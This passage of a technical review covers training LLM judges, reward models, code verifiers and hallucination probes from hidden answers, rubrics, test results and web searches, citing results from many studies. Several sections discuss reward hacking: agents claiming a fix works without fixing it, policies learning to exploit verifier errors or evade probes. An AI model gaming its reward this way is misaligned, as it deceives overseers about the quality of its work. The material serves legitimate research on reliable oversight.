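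Averaging also has a drawback specific to written verdicts. The earlier example of 1,000 coding attempts illustrates it, though this calculation is an inference and not a published result. An evaluator that scored clean logs at 0.9 and messy logs at 0.3 judged 82% of the attempts correctly. Now suppose a teacher that has the test results writes critiques, and a judge without them learns to imitate those critiques perfectly. For a clean log, the judge writes a critique that ends in "pass" 90% of the time and "fail" 10% of the time, regardless of which attempts actually failed. It is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of clean cases and, by the same calculation, 58% of messy ones, or 72% overall. The judge has the same information as the evaluator that outputs a score, but it is ten points less accurate because it imitates the teacher's definite verdicts instead of giving a probability.

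The developer can recover those ten points by sampling many critiques of each attempt and taking the majority verdict. The share of critiques that end in "pass" is then close to 0.9 or 0.3, the score the simpler evaluator would have given at once. This works only if the judge's critiques still vary. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* found that students of hinted teachers produced less varied responses, and that sampling more responses stopped improving accuracy.

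## Reward models and judges trained with hidden answers or rubrics

A judge that has the correct answer in its prompt only has to compare it with the response, while a judge without the answer has to solve the problem or find the mistake. Developers hope that labels made with the answer can teach a judge to do the harder task, so it helps to know first how much accuracy a judge loses without the answer.

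### The same judge with and without the answer

Yan and colleagues made this comparison on VerifyBench, where guessing yields 50%, for Qwen3-32B and eleven other language models.

| Judge | Accuracy with the answer | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 62.10% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00% | 74.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.00% | 75.75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.80% | 78.90% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.80% | 80.15% |
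| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.25% | 75.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.95% | 55.35% |

The smallest Qwen3 judge with the answer was slightly more accurate than the largest one without it. The loss from removing the answer fell from 19.0 points for the smallest Qwen3 model to 13.65 for the largest, though not with every increase in size. This fits a computation gap, since larger models can work out more of the answers themselves. The 3-billion-parameter Llama lost only 5.6 points because it made poor use of the answer when it had it. Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, also found that judges without a reference failed on questions they could not answer themselves.

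Reward models trained to work without a reference had similar trouble. Every VerifyBench question comes with one correct and one incorrect response, and Yan and colleagues measured how often a reward model scored the correct one higher. Four general-purpose reward models did so for 62% to 70% of the questions, and two specialised ones for 76% and 78%. One of the general-purpose models ranks 93% of pairs correctly on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, but only 63% on VerifyBench. A reward model that is good at recognising the kind of response people prefer can therefore still be poor at telling whether an answer is right.

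References help less when a question has no single correct answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models choose the better response in each pair of responses to general instructions, and compared their choices with human ones. Adding a GPT-4o response as a reference to two existing prompts raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 74.0% and from 72.5% to 74.8%. A more detailed prompt, which told the judge to check facts against the reference and mark down material that went beyond it, reached 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for their own prompt without a reference.

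Judges can get some of this benefit from references they write themselves. When Shi and colleagues had each judge write its own reference first, accuracy was 73.3%, 0.7 points lower than with GPT-4o's references and the same prompt.

### Which way the errors go

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge without the answer is too lenient or too strict. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on this from tool calling, where a model must call the right software function with the right values. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro judged the calls of three voice models, with and without seeing the correct call. All three models scored higher when the judges couldn't see it. For two of them, the increase was statistically significant with both judges.

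Judges in this study were stricter when they had the answer. Judges without it may miss errors, but Laskar and colleagues suggest that judges with it penalise harmless departures, such as a call that words a search query differently from the stored version but works just as well. Their human check doesn't show which explanation is right, because it compared the two judges, Gemini and GPT-5, with each other. Experts favoured Gemini's verdict in 52% of the disputed cases and GPT-5's in 48%.

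Judges can accept wrong answers even when they are shown the correct one. To build a harder test set, Yan and colleagues collected 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. Human annotators found that 709 of the responses were wrong, and Yan and colleagues attribute this to a tendency of larger models to accept incorrect answers. Qwen3-32B judged 71.8% of the set correctly, compared with 70.9% for a judge that rejected every response. Cases that divide judges this way are unusual, but they are also where developers most need correct labels.

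Such errors can ruin a training run. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems whose answers are formulas, matrices and other complex expressions. They compared three verifiers as sources of reward, all of which were given the reference answer. Before training, the model averaged 13.3% across their tests.

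| Verifier | Agreement with humans on disputed cases | Model's average after training |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 6% | 16.3% |
| Small fine-tuned verifier | 83% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95% | 31.8% |

The first column is unfair to the rule-based program, because the 168 disputed cases are those where it disagreed with OpenAI's o3, and o3 was usually right. The second row is surprising. About one in six of the answers that the fine-tuned verifier accepted were wrong, and a policy in training could learn to produce more of these wrong answers. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage, although they did not trace how the damage happened. On problems with mostly numerical answers, the choice of verifier made little difference.

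In a more controlled setting, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much less a policy improves when its judge lacks the answer. They used logic puzzles in which every person either always lies or always tells the truth. Gemma 3 4B solved 31.0% of the puzzles before training. One round of training on its own verdicts, made without the answers, raised this to 40.7%, while one round on verdicts based on the known answers raised it to 46.6%. Training without the answers thus gave about 60% of the improvement that training with them did.

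### Turning a known answer into labels

A developer who has the correct answers can use them to train a judge that will work without them. The simplest way is to collect many solutions, compare each final answer with the known one, and label the whole solution right or wrong. Mistakes in the comparison produce wrong labels. Yan and colleagues found that judges often reject a correct expression because it isn't simplified, or a correct list because the values are in a different order. A solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is still labeled right.

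Process reward models score each step of a solution, so they need a label for each step. Human annotators can provide these labels, but slowly. *Math-Shepherd* (2024) showed how to make them from only the final answer. A model writes several continuations from each step, and a program counts how many reach the known answer. The "soft" label is the share that reach it, and the "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

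Suppose the known answer is 42 and the model writes eight continuations from each of three steps:

| Step | Is the step valid? | Continuations that reach 42 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | Yes | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Drops a minus sign | No | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Divides both sides by 2 | Yes, given the line before | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hard label for the second step is wrong because one continuation happened to correct the missing sign, or contained a second mistake that cancelled the first. The label for the third step is also misleading, because the division is correct and the error came earlier.

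Lucky continuations can often give a wrong step a positive label. If each continuation from a wrong step has a 10% chance of reaching the answer, the chance that at least one of eight does is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. With 16 continuations it rises to 81%, so sampling more continuations makes a false positive hard label more likely. On multiple-choice questions with four options, eight continuations that end in random guesses produce a false positive label 90% of the time.

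More continuations improve the soft label, which settles at 0.10 for such a step. But a valid step can also get 0.10 if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model that writes the continuations. The soft label estimates how likely that model is to finish correctly from that step, so it misleads developers only if they take a high score to mean that the step itself is valid.

In *RelPRM*, Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026) found what may be a consequence of this in VisualPRM, a reward model for problems with images that was trained on step labels made by counting continuations. For each of 100 questions, they wrote correct and incorrect versions of a calculation and of a statement about the picture. VisualPRM scored the correct calculation higher in 95 cases, but the correct statement higher in only 64. In one problem about a triangle, changing the result of a calculation from 10 to 11 lowered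 the score from 0.818 to 0.037, but calling a side "opposite" an angle when it was adjacent raised the score from 0.924 to 0.963.

Gui and colleagues attribute part of this to the labels. A solution can get an arrow's direction wrong, never use that fact again, and still reach the right answer, so the misreading gets a good label. The experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that reading diagrams is harder for the model than arithmetic. They then trained the same model on some of its old training data and 432,000 solutions about computer-generated scenes. A program with access to each scene's contents labelled the steps in the new solutions. The model's accuracy on a test of such scenes rose from 58.6% to 65.1%. This shows that the skill can be taught, but some of the gain may come from practice on this kind of picture rather than from the labels.

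Evaluators with such flaws can still be useful. VisualPRM raised another model's average accuracy on seven visual reasoning benchmarks from 32.8% to 41.2% by choosing among eight of that model's solutions to each problem. Selection works as long as the evaluator ranks good solutions above bad ones often enough, even if it misjudges many individual steps.

Mathematics is a favourable case for all of these methods because the problem determines the answer. One known answer is also enough to label any number of attempts at the same problem, including attempts by models built after the answer was written.

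### Practising on the answers the judge will meet

That advantage matters because a judge's training depends on whose answers it is trained on. Here, "on-policy" training uses answers from the policy the judge will later score, and "off-policy" training uses answers from other sources.

Aggarwal and colleagues first used reinforcement learning, with rewards that a program can check, to train a language model to act as a reward model that reasons before it gives a verdict. They then used this model's comparisons between several answers as the reward for training a policy. Judges trained on-policy produced better policies than judges trained off-policy. They also did better than language models that were only prompted to judge, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

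The conditional mean suggests one reason, though this is an inference and not part of their study. Suppose many solutions end by checking the result. When other models write such a check, 90% of their solutions are correct, but the policy often writes a check without doing it properly, and only 60% of its checked solutions are correct. If the judge can't tell a proper check from an empty one, off-policy training leads it to give every checked solution a score of 0.9, while on-policy training leads it to 0.6, which is the right score for the answers it will judge in use.

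The right score also changes as the policy changes. If the judge's rewards lead the policy to write more closing checks, the share that are correct may fall further. A developer with known answers can easily label a fresh batch of the policy's solutions and retrain the judge, whereas human labels would require new annotation every round.

### A hidden rubric for a judge that writes its own

In all the methods so far, the hidden answer affects the judge only through labels or rewards. Three methods from 2026 also show hidden information to a teacher, using the self-distillation described in the previous section.

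Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained judges that compare two responses by writing a rubric, giving a verdict on each criterion, and then choosing a winner. In their tests, the usual training, which rewards a judge only for its final choice, raised the accuracy of that choice from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered the accuracy of the verdicts on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. Their method, STEP-GRM, addresses this problem.

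In STEP-GRM, the student sees the prompt and the two responses. It writes a full evaluation, and the teacher, a copy of the same model, rereads that evaluation with a reference rubric in its prompt. Let $\Delta_t$ be the logarithm of the teacher's probability for token $t$ minus the logarithm of the student's. The training loss is the average over all tokens of

$$g_t\,\Delta_t,\qquad g_t=\sigma(5\Delta_t),$$

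where training treats the weight $g_t$ as a fixed number. If the teacher's probability is also held fixed, the only way to lower the loss is to make the student's own tokens more likely, in proportion to their weights. The weight acts as the filter. A token that the rubric makes twice as likely has a weight of 32/33, and one that it makes half as likely has a weight of 1/33. The student therefore repeats the choices that the rubric supports and learns almost nothing from the others.

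The reference rubrics came from a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, which judged the same pairs of responses. Chen and colleagues kept a rubric only if the large model picked the same winner as the dataset label. The student sees everything the large model saw about the responses, so it mostly faces a computation gap.

The second signal in STEP-GRM comes from a separate small model, which receives the two responses and a single criterion and decides which response does better on it. The small model never sees the judge's other verdicts or its choice of winner, so it can't adjust its answer to fit them. The judge earns reward for agreeing with the small model.

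| Training of the 4-billion-parameter judge | Average on two benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Reward for the final choice only | 78.3 |
| STEP-GRM without the hidden rubric | 78.9 |
| STEP-GRM with the rubric but without the filter | 79.0 |
| STEP-GRM without the single-criterion model | 78.6 |
| Full STEP-GRM | 79.7 |

The hidden rubric added 0.8 points with the filter and only 0.1 without it. These differences are small, and the paper gives no error margins for them. The rubric had a clearer effect on the criteria the judge wrote. On a separate set with human feedback, it raised the match between the judge's criteria and the human ones from 28.8 to 35.3, but raised the accuracy of the judge's final choices by only half a point. A language model did the matching, so the match scores also depend on that model's judgment.

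The loss limits what this method can teach, since the teacher only rates tokens that the student judge has written. If the judge never writes that a medical answer should be checked for drug interactions, training has no such sentence to make more likely, so the reference rubric can't add that criterion.

### A hidden answer for a model that writes rubrics

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, used a reference answer to teach a model to write rubrics. The student sees only the question $x$ and writes a rubric $r$. The teacher also sees the reference answer $y^{*}$, and the loss compares their probabilities for each next token of the student's rubric:

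$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\,|\,x,y^{*},r_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_S(\cdot\,|\,x,r_{<t})\big).$$

The loss weights every token equally and does not filter the teacher's suggestions. The student could therefore learn to make unsupported claims, as other students did when their teachers were given hints, though the study does not measure this. For example, a student that can't work out a pH might still write a rubric that requires a specific figure. If that figure were wrong, a judge that relied on it would reject the correct answer.

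Gu and colleagues tested the rubrics indirectly, by having a second teacher use them to train Qwen3-8B to answer science questions. The resulting model averaged 70.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 69.9 when an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the rubrics and 70.7 when the larger Qwen3-14B did. Training the rubric writer with the hidden answer therefore raised the average about as much as using a model nearly twice the size.

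But the controls show that most of the improvement did not depend on good rubrics. The model averaged 65.9 before training. It reached 70.0 with rubrics taken from other questions, which is 4.1 points of the total 4.7-point improvement, and 69.9 with one generic rubric for every question. The hidden answer can account for less than a point of the improvement. The experiment also does not show whether the rubrics would make a judge more accurate.

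When many responses are acceptable, rubrics may be better hidden information than reference answers. Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026) found this in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* when they trained models to answer health questions. They attribute this to the reference answer, which pulls the model towards just one of the good responses.

### A simpler picture for a judge of visual steps

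Gui and colleagues used a third kind of hidden information to improve VisualPRM. Their student, RelPRM, receives the full image, the question and the solution so far, and outputs a probability that the latest step is correct. The teacher is the same model, but it receives a simplified image in which a program has removed or faded the irrelevant objects. For a question about a path through a network, for example, the simplified image keeps all the points and connections on the path.

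Let $P_T$ and $P_S$ be the teacher's and the student's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect", and let $y$ be the verified label. The extra loss is

$$w\,\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,P_S),$$

where $w$ is 1 if the teacher favours the true label and gives it more probability than the student does, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a step falsely claims that one square is to the left of another. If the student gives "correct" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the loss pulls the student towards 0.2. If the teacher gives it 0.7, the filter blocks the teacher and the student learns from the label alone.

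| Version | General visual problems | Visual relations |
|---|---|---|
| Without self-distillation | 64.5 | 67.3 |
| With self-distillation, no filter | 65.4 | 67.5 |
| Full RelPRM | 66.2 | 68.4 |

Everything in the simplified image is also in the full one, so the student can learn to find it. Guessing gives 50 on both tests. The filter accounts for about half of the improvement on the first test and most of it on the second. The full method, which also trains the scores to respond sensibly when someone edits the picture, raised the number of correctly ranked statements on the 100-question test from 64 to 82.

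STEP-GRM's filter measures whether the rubric makes a token more likely, so it does not protect against a poor rubric. RelPRM's filter compares the teacher's output with a verified label, which is possible only because a program has checked each step.

Even a filter based on true labels can introduce a bias if the teacher is better at recognising one kind of case. The following calculation applies RelPRM's loss to an invented example. Suppose that half of a group of steps are correct, and that they all look the same to the student. The teacher gives the correct ones 0.9 and the incorrect ones 0.6. It passes the filter on the correct steps and fails on the incorrect ones, so the student only ever hears from it when the step is correct. If the extra loss has weight $\lambda$, the student's best score for the whole group is

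$$\frac{0.5+0.5\lambda\times 0.9}{1+0.5\lambda}.$$

With RelPRM's weight of 0.1, this is 0.52, close to the true rate of 0.5. With a weight of 1, it is 0.63, so the judge has become too lenient even though every label was right. A developer can check for this leniency by counting how often the filter keeps the teacher's output on correct and on incorrect cases.

### When the judge overrules the reference

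All of this assumes that an overseer with the reference answer uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing reference answers with wrong ones and telling judges to grade by the reference they were given. Each replaced reference came with two responses, one that matched it and one that gave the original answer. A judge that follows the reference accepts the first and rejects the second. These are the results for science questions, with replacements drawn at random from the answers to other questions:

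| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Most of the errors were rejections of a response that matched the reference, but a judge that rejects both responses still scores 50%. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 35.1%, so it must have accepted the original answer, which contradicted the reference in its prompt, in at least 30% of cases.

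Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' prior knowledge. When they replaced the reference with the judge's own answer, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. Larger models were not reliably better, and neither detailed instructions nor a request to reason step by step solved the problem. However, the two models in the table trained to reason did much better than the rest. The drops were also smaller when the replacement was plausible. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. Mistakes in real answer keys are probably more like these plausible replacements than random ones.

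A judge that ignores wrong references can be useful for catching errors in the answer key. But it also overrules correct references when its own belief is wrong, which is when the answer key was supposed to help most. If the judge produces training labels, its misconceptions end up in the labels, and an evaluator built from a similar model may well start out with the same misconceptions. This consequence for training is an inference, since Lee and colleagues studied only the verdicts.

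Wrong references do more harm when the errors are systematic than when they are random. If 4% of the answers in a key are wrong at random, a well-trained evaluator learns to score correct solutions at about 0.96, and hardly any of its verdicts change. If the key is out of date on one topic, every label on that topic has the same error, and the evaluator learns the error as though it were a rule. Tests based on the same key won't reveal this, because they count the evaluator's mistakes as correct verdicts and mark down a judge that works out the right answer without the reference.

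## Evaluators trained on the results of tests, tools and web searches

Overseers who run tests or search the web collect new evidence about each output after the policy writes it, whereas an answer key exists beforehand. The evaluator trained on their labels has to judge outputs by reading them, without running tests or searching. Researchers have studied this training setup most closely for code and factual claims.

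### A code verifier that never runs code

Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 attempts by three coding models and kept about 100,000 to train their reward model. They dropped every task that no attempt had solved, since its tests were probably too strict or its description too vague. This removes some tests that reject correct work, but not tests that accept faulty work.

They compared the resulting verifier with two earlier ones that also only read attempts, from the SWE-Gym and DeepSWE projects. For each of 500 problems, each verifier picked one of 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max. The calibration error is the average gap between a verifier's scores and the success rate of attempts with similar scores.

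| Verifier | AUROC | Calibration error | Problems solved by its picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

A single attempt solved 67.0%, so the two earlier verifiers did slightly worse than no verifier, although their AUROC was close to SWE-RM's. AUROC measures how well a verifier ranks all the attempts, but the pick depends only on the highest score, so one failed attempt with an inflated score can make the pick wrong. The verifier's token limit also matters. When Shum and colleagues limited a verifier to 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts, and its picks solved 67.4%. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and its picks solved 74.4%.

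SWE-RM's picks also beat those of two verifiers that do run code (65.0% and 67.6%). Those verifiers ran model-written tests, which are much less reliable than a project's own hidden tests.

The verifier needed many labeled examples. When it was trained on fewer than 5,000, having it choose from more attempts could lower the success rate. A verifier trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

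### Scores that work for choosing but not for training

Shum and colleagues found that two verifiers can be about equally good at picking attempts but perform very differently when their scores are used as rewards. Picking attempts with verifier A improved the success rate by 4.7 points, compared with 4.5 for verifier B. But A's AUROC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was a third of B's. A policy trained on A's scores improved steadily, while training on B's scores became unstable and collapsed.

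Each verifier was trained on 20,000 attempts. A's training data contained two successes for every failure and came from several policies. B's contained four failures for every success, all from a policy other than the one B would score.

The mixture probably explains some of B's poor calibration, though Shum and colleagues don't make this argument. A verifier learns the average label in its training data, which depends on how common successes are there. Suppose B gives an attempt a score of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. The overall odds of success were 1 to 4 in B's training data, but they are 2 to 1, eight times as high, for a policy that solves two thirds of its problems. If the evidence in transcripts means the same in both settings, the odds for this attempt should also be eight times as high, which makes them 8 to 1, a score of 0.89. A developer who knows both success rates can make this correction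 without retraining.

For a reward to change the policy in the same way, on average, as the true results would, it has to equal the success rate among attempts with the same transcript. Shum and colleagues also argue that calibration is enough, but a verifier that gives every attempt the average success rate is calibrated too, and its average update is zero because it rewards every attempt equally.

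Their final reward combines the score $s$, between 0 and 1, with the hidden tests:

$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}1+s & \text{if the tests pass}\\ -0.5+s & \text{if the attempt is unfinished}\\ s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A failed attempt can therefore never get a higher reward than a successful one, however much the verifier overrates it. The verifier's score only ranks attempts with the same test result. It can still mislead the policy when every attempt at a task fails, because the policy then learns from the score alone.

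When the policy was rewarded for both the verifier's score and test results, it solved 54.8% of the 500 problems, compared with 51.8% when it was rewarded for test results alone. The combined reward also led by 1.5 to 2.5 points on four other benchmarks. With the verifier's score alone, the policy improved faster early in training but had a lower final result. With a poorly calibrated verifier, trained on only 5,000 examples, the policy's benchmark scores were between half and two thirds of those it reached with test results.

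### What the verifier takes from a transcript

Earlier in 2025, Jain, Singh and colleagues examined what such verifiers rely on in *R2E-Gym*. Their agent solved 34.4% of the same 500 problems in one attempt and 64.4% in at least one of 26 attempts. They trained a 14-billion-parameter verifier to choose among the 26 attempts, then trained others with parts of the input removed.

| Verifier's input | Attempts judged correctly | Problems solved by its picks |
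|---|---|---|
| Transcript and final code change | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Without the agent's written thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Final code change only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The verifier did worse when it saw only the code change, even though the code change alone determines whether the tests pass. Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies heavily on other cues, such as the agent's thoughts. In one example, it accepted a faulty attempt, and its attention, a measure of how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, was highest on the agent's statements that it had reproduced the problem and that the fix worked.

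Their table supports a milder conclusion. Removing the thoughts lowered the score by only 1.4 points, or seven problems, while removing the whole transcript lowered it by 5.2. The rest of the transcript includes the output of commands the agent ran, which is good evidence about the code. High attention in one example doesn't prove that the announcements caused the verdict. Still, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) also lists sensitivity to stylistic patterns as a weakness of verifiers that don't run anything.

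An agent's statement that its fix works is weak evidence that the tests pass. Agents probably write it more often after a real success, so a verifier should give it some weight. This becomes a problem when the verifier's score is used as a reward, because claiming success is much easier than fixing the code.

### Predicting execution, or running the code after all

A verifier could depend less on such cues if it were better at working out what code does. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan et al., 2026) trained coding agents to do this. Before each command, the agent writes down what it expects to happen, such as a test passing, and whether it trusts the forecast. Running the command then shows whether the forecast was correct. During reinforcement learning, the share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69%. Some of the rise may come from the agent choosing more predictable commands, but it suggests that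 a good part of the gap between reading code and running it is a computation gap.

The reward for trusting a forecast discourages guessing. The agent gains $\alpha$ when it trusts a correct forecast and loses $\alpha q/(1-q)$ when it trusts a wrong one, where $q$ is the accuracy the developer wants. At $q=0.8$, the loss is four times the gain, so trusting a forecast raises the agent's expected reward only if the forecast is more than 80% likely to be right. Before this stage, the agent had imitated examples whose forecasts were filled in after the commands had run. Ge and colleagues prove a bound on how far such an agent can fall short of its examples. One term in the bound comes from this hindsight and doesn't shrink with better imitation.

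The other option is to give the verifier some execution results when it is used. Jain and colleagues trained a second agent to write ten tests for each problem and ran them on the attempts, along with the project's existing tests. Choosing attempts by these results alone solved 43.7% of the problems, about the same as choosing by reading them. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the best-ranked correct attempts from the best-ranked wrong ones. A few tests passed wrong attempts and failed correct ones.

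Combining the reading verifier with tests solved 51.0%. The method keeps only the attempts that the reading verifier scores highest, then ranks them by the number of tests they pass, using the reading score to break ties. Tests can reveal that a claim of success is false, and the reading verifier can separate attempts that pass the same tests. Without the initial filtering by reading score, the method solved 49.8%. The filtering may help by limiting the damage from faulty tests.

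Agents that operate ordinary software through its windows and buttons are harder to evaluate, because a recording of the screen may not show whether a file was saved or a setting changed. *VeriCUA* (2026) argues that a verifier for such agents has to use the software to gather further evidence.

### Predicting what a web search would find

Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on web-search labels detect many invented details using only a model's activations, even though a reader can't tell from a biography alone whether a date in it is right.

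Their questions called for long answers on subjects such as medicine, court cases and well-known people. After its search, Claude marked each detail as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two labels count as invented for training. A true but obscure fact can therefore be labelled as invented, so the probe learns whether a search would support a detail rather than whether it was invented.

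The simplest probe takes the activations $h_i$ at token $i$, from a layer near the end of the model, and outputs $p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)$, the probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights.

One label covers a whole phrase, although the error may be in a single token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong. The loss therefore has two parts:

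$$(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \ell\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is cross-entropy, $y_i$ is the label of token $i$, and $y_s$ is the label of phrase $s$. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a marked phrase and 1 elsewhere. Suppose an invented phrase has three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first part gives a loss of 4.02, mostly from the two harmless tokens. The second part uses only the highest score and gives 0.11. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe gets a signal at every token at first and later needs to find only the token that shows the phrase is invented.

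The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison method, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

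The probes were trained without any medical or mathematical test data. On trivia, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on trivia, but probes trained only on trivia fell about 0.10 short of the long-answer probes on long answers. This is a drawback for developers because short questions are cheaper to label.

The best probe detected 72% of the invented details in long factual answers, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for deployment. When they used a probe to make a model stop and say that it didn't know, the model gave meaningfully fewer false answers but also lost about half of its correct ones.

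Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained a small neural network on the same kind of labels and report an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.90 for a simple probe. The accuracy figures in their table are identical to the AUROC figures, which suggests a mistake in one of the columns. At a 10% false alarm rate, the network caught 70% of invented details, only slightly more than the simple probe's 69%.

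### Whether the probe detects a writer's ignorance

The usual explanation for these results is that the probe lacks the search result but can detect whether the model recalled a detail or made it up. A model's activations when it recalls a familiar date differ from those when it makes up a plausible one. Obeso and colleagues cite earlier work that found internal features for whether a model recognises a person or thing. Invented details tend to be wrong, so detecting them helps the probe predict what the search will show.

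Their own transfer results complicate this account. When a probe built on one model read text written by another, its AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. Such a probe has no access to the writing model's activations, so it has to rely on signs in the text or on its own model's knowledge of the subject. Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, and all probes did worse on text from larger models. Both findings make sense if the reading model's knowledge affects the probe's accuracy.

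The two accounts are compatible, because language models learn from much the same text and a fact that is obscure to one is likely to be obscure to the others. If the model reading a text doesn't recognise a citation, that is some evidence that the model that wrote it hadn't learned it either. A developer can therefore monitor a closed model with a probe on an open one, though this requires running the open model over the text.

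*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) reports similar evidence from a different method, which was to ask models directly whether their statements were false. The models detected more of their errors on subjects where they had more knowledge. The errors they detected came from failures of recall, which the paper distinguishes from errors caused by false information in the training data.

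### Errors that a model has learned as facts

False information in the training data is the hardest case for this explanation. Suppose hundreds of web pages repeat a wrong birth year for a composer. A model trained on those pages recalls the year as readily as a true one. The overseer finds a reliable biography and labels the year as invented, but the model's activations contain no sign of ignorance for the probe to detect.

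*Believe It or Not* (2025) shows that models easily absorb such errors. Training on documents that described false facts led models to treat those facts as true, even when each document opened with a warning that its contents were false. The warnings helped only when the falsehoods were egregious.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that internal states reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, rather than whether its output is true. As expected, detectors worked well on errors unconnected to what the model had learned about the subject, but struggled with errors that came from the same recall process as correct answers. These recall errors were also more common on popular topics. The paper recommends measuring the two kinds of error separately. The AUROC figures above combine them, so they don't show how well the search-trained probes detect recall errors.

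More labels of the same sort wouldn't help much, because the best score is a conditional mean. Suppose a model readily recalls 1,000 details, of which 970 are right and 30 are widely repeated mistakes. If their activations look alike, the best score for each is 0.03, the fraction that are wrong, so the probe passes all 30 mistakes. A probe with adapters might memorise the mistakes in its training data, but this wouldn't help it catch new ones.

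Labels based on web searches can also be wrong. If a search returns the same pages that misled the model, the overseer may mark the wrong year as supported. The model's answer, the label and the probe's output will then match, and a test built from the same searches won't reveal the error, as with an outdated answer key.

### Using the probes as rewards

Search-based labels are too expensive to produce for every answer in reinforcement learning, so probes are an attractive substitute. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B to correct its own factual errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search supplied the labels for four probes. Two find factual claims in an answer and estimate whether each is false. Gemma then keeps, retracts or corrects each claim that looks false. The other two probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores make up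 most of the reward. Running the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with search.

The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer errors without correction, 13 came from its corrections, and 35 came from leaving the corrections in the text, which made the model more careful in what it wrote next. This last effect requires the probes to keep running in use. Part of it needs no reinforcement learning, since the original model with the same monitoring produced around 31% fewer false claims.

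A policy trained against a probe might learn to exploit it, either by changing its activations so that the probe no longer recognises a false claim or by finding wording that the probe overrates. Prasad and colleagues prevented the first by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the policy's text, and they found no sign of the second. As the reward rose during training, more of the model's corrections also passed Gemini's search-based check, and this was still true after 360 steps. Answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so the model didn't improve by saying less.

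The reward probes also worked on the trained model. They chose the best of 32 corrections about as well from its activations as from those of the frozen copy, though this result comes from a single run. The probes for detecting false claims, which the policy was never trained to satisfy, caught 56% of false claims in use, and 85% of their flags were correct.

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might still teach the policy to evade the probes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that this is what usually happens with coding agents, as a fixed verifier guides the policy for a while and then the policy starts to exploit its errors. Gemini also labelled the training data and graded the final results, so its consistent mistakes would count as successes, although the researchers checked samples by hand. A probe that can't recognise a falsehood the model has learned would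 reward a "correction" that states it. Prasad and colleagues didn't test this last possibility, which is an inference from the studies of recall.
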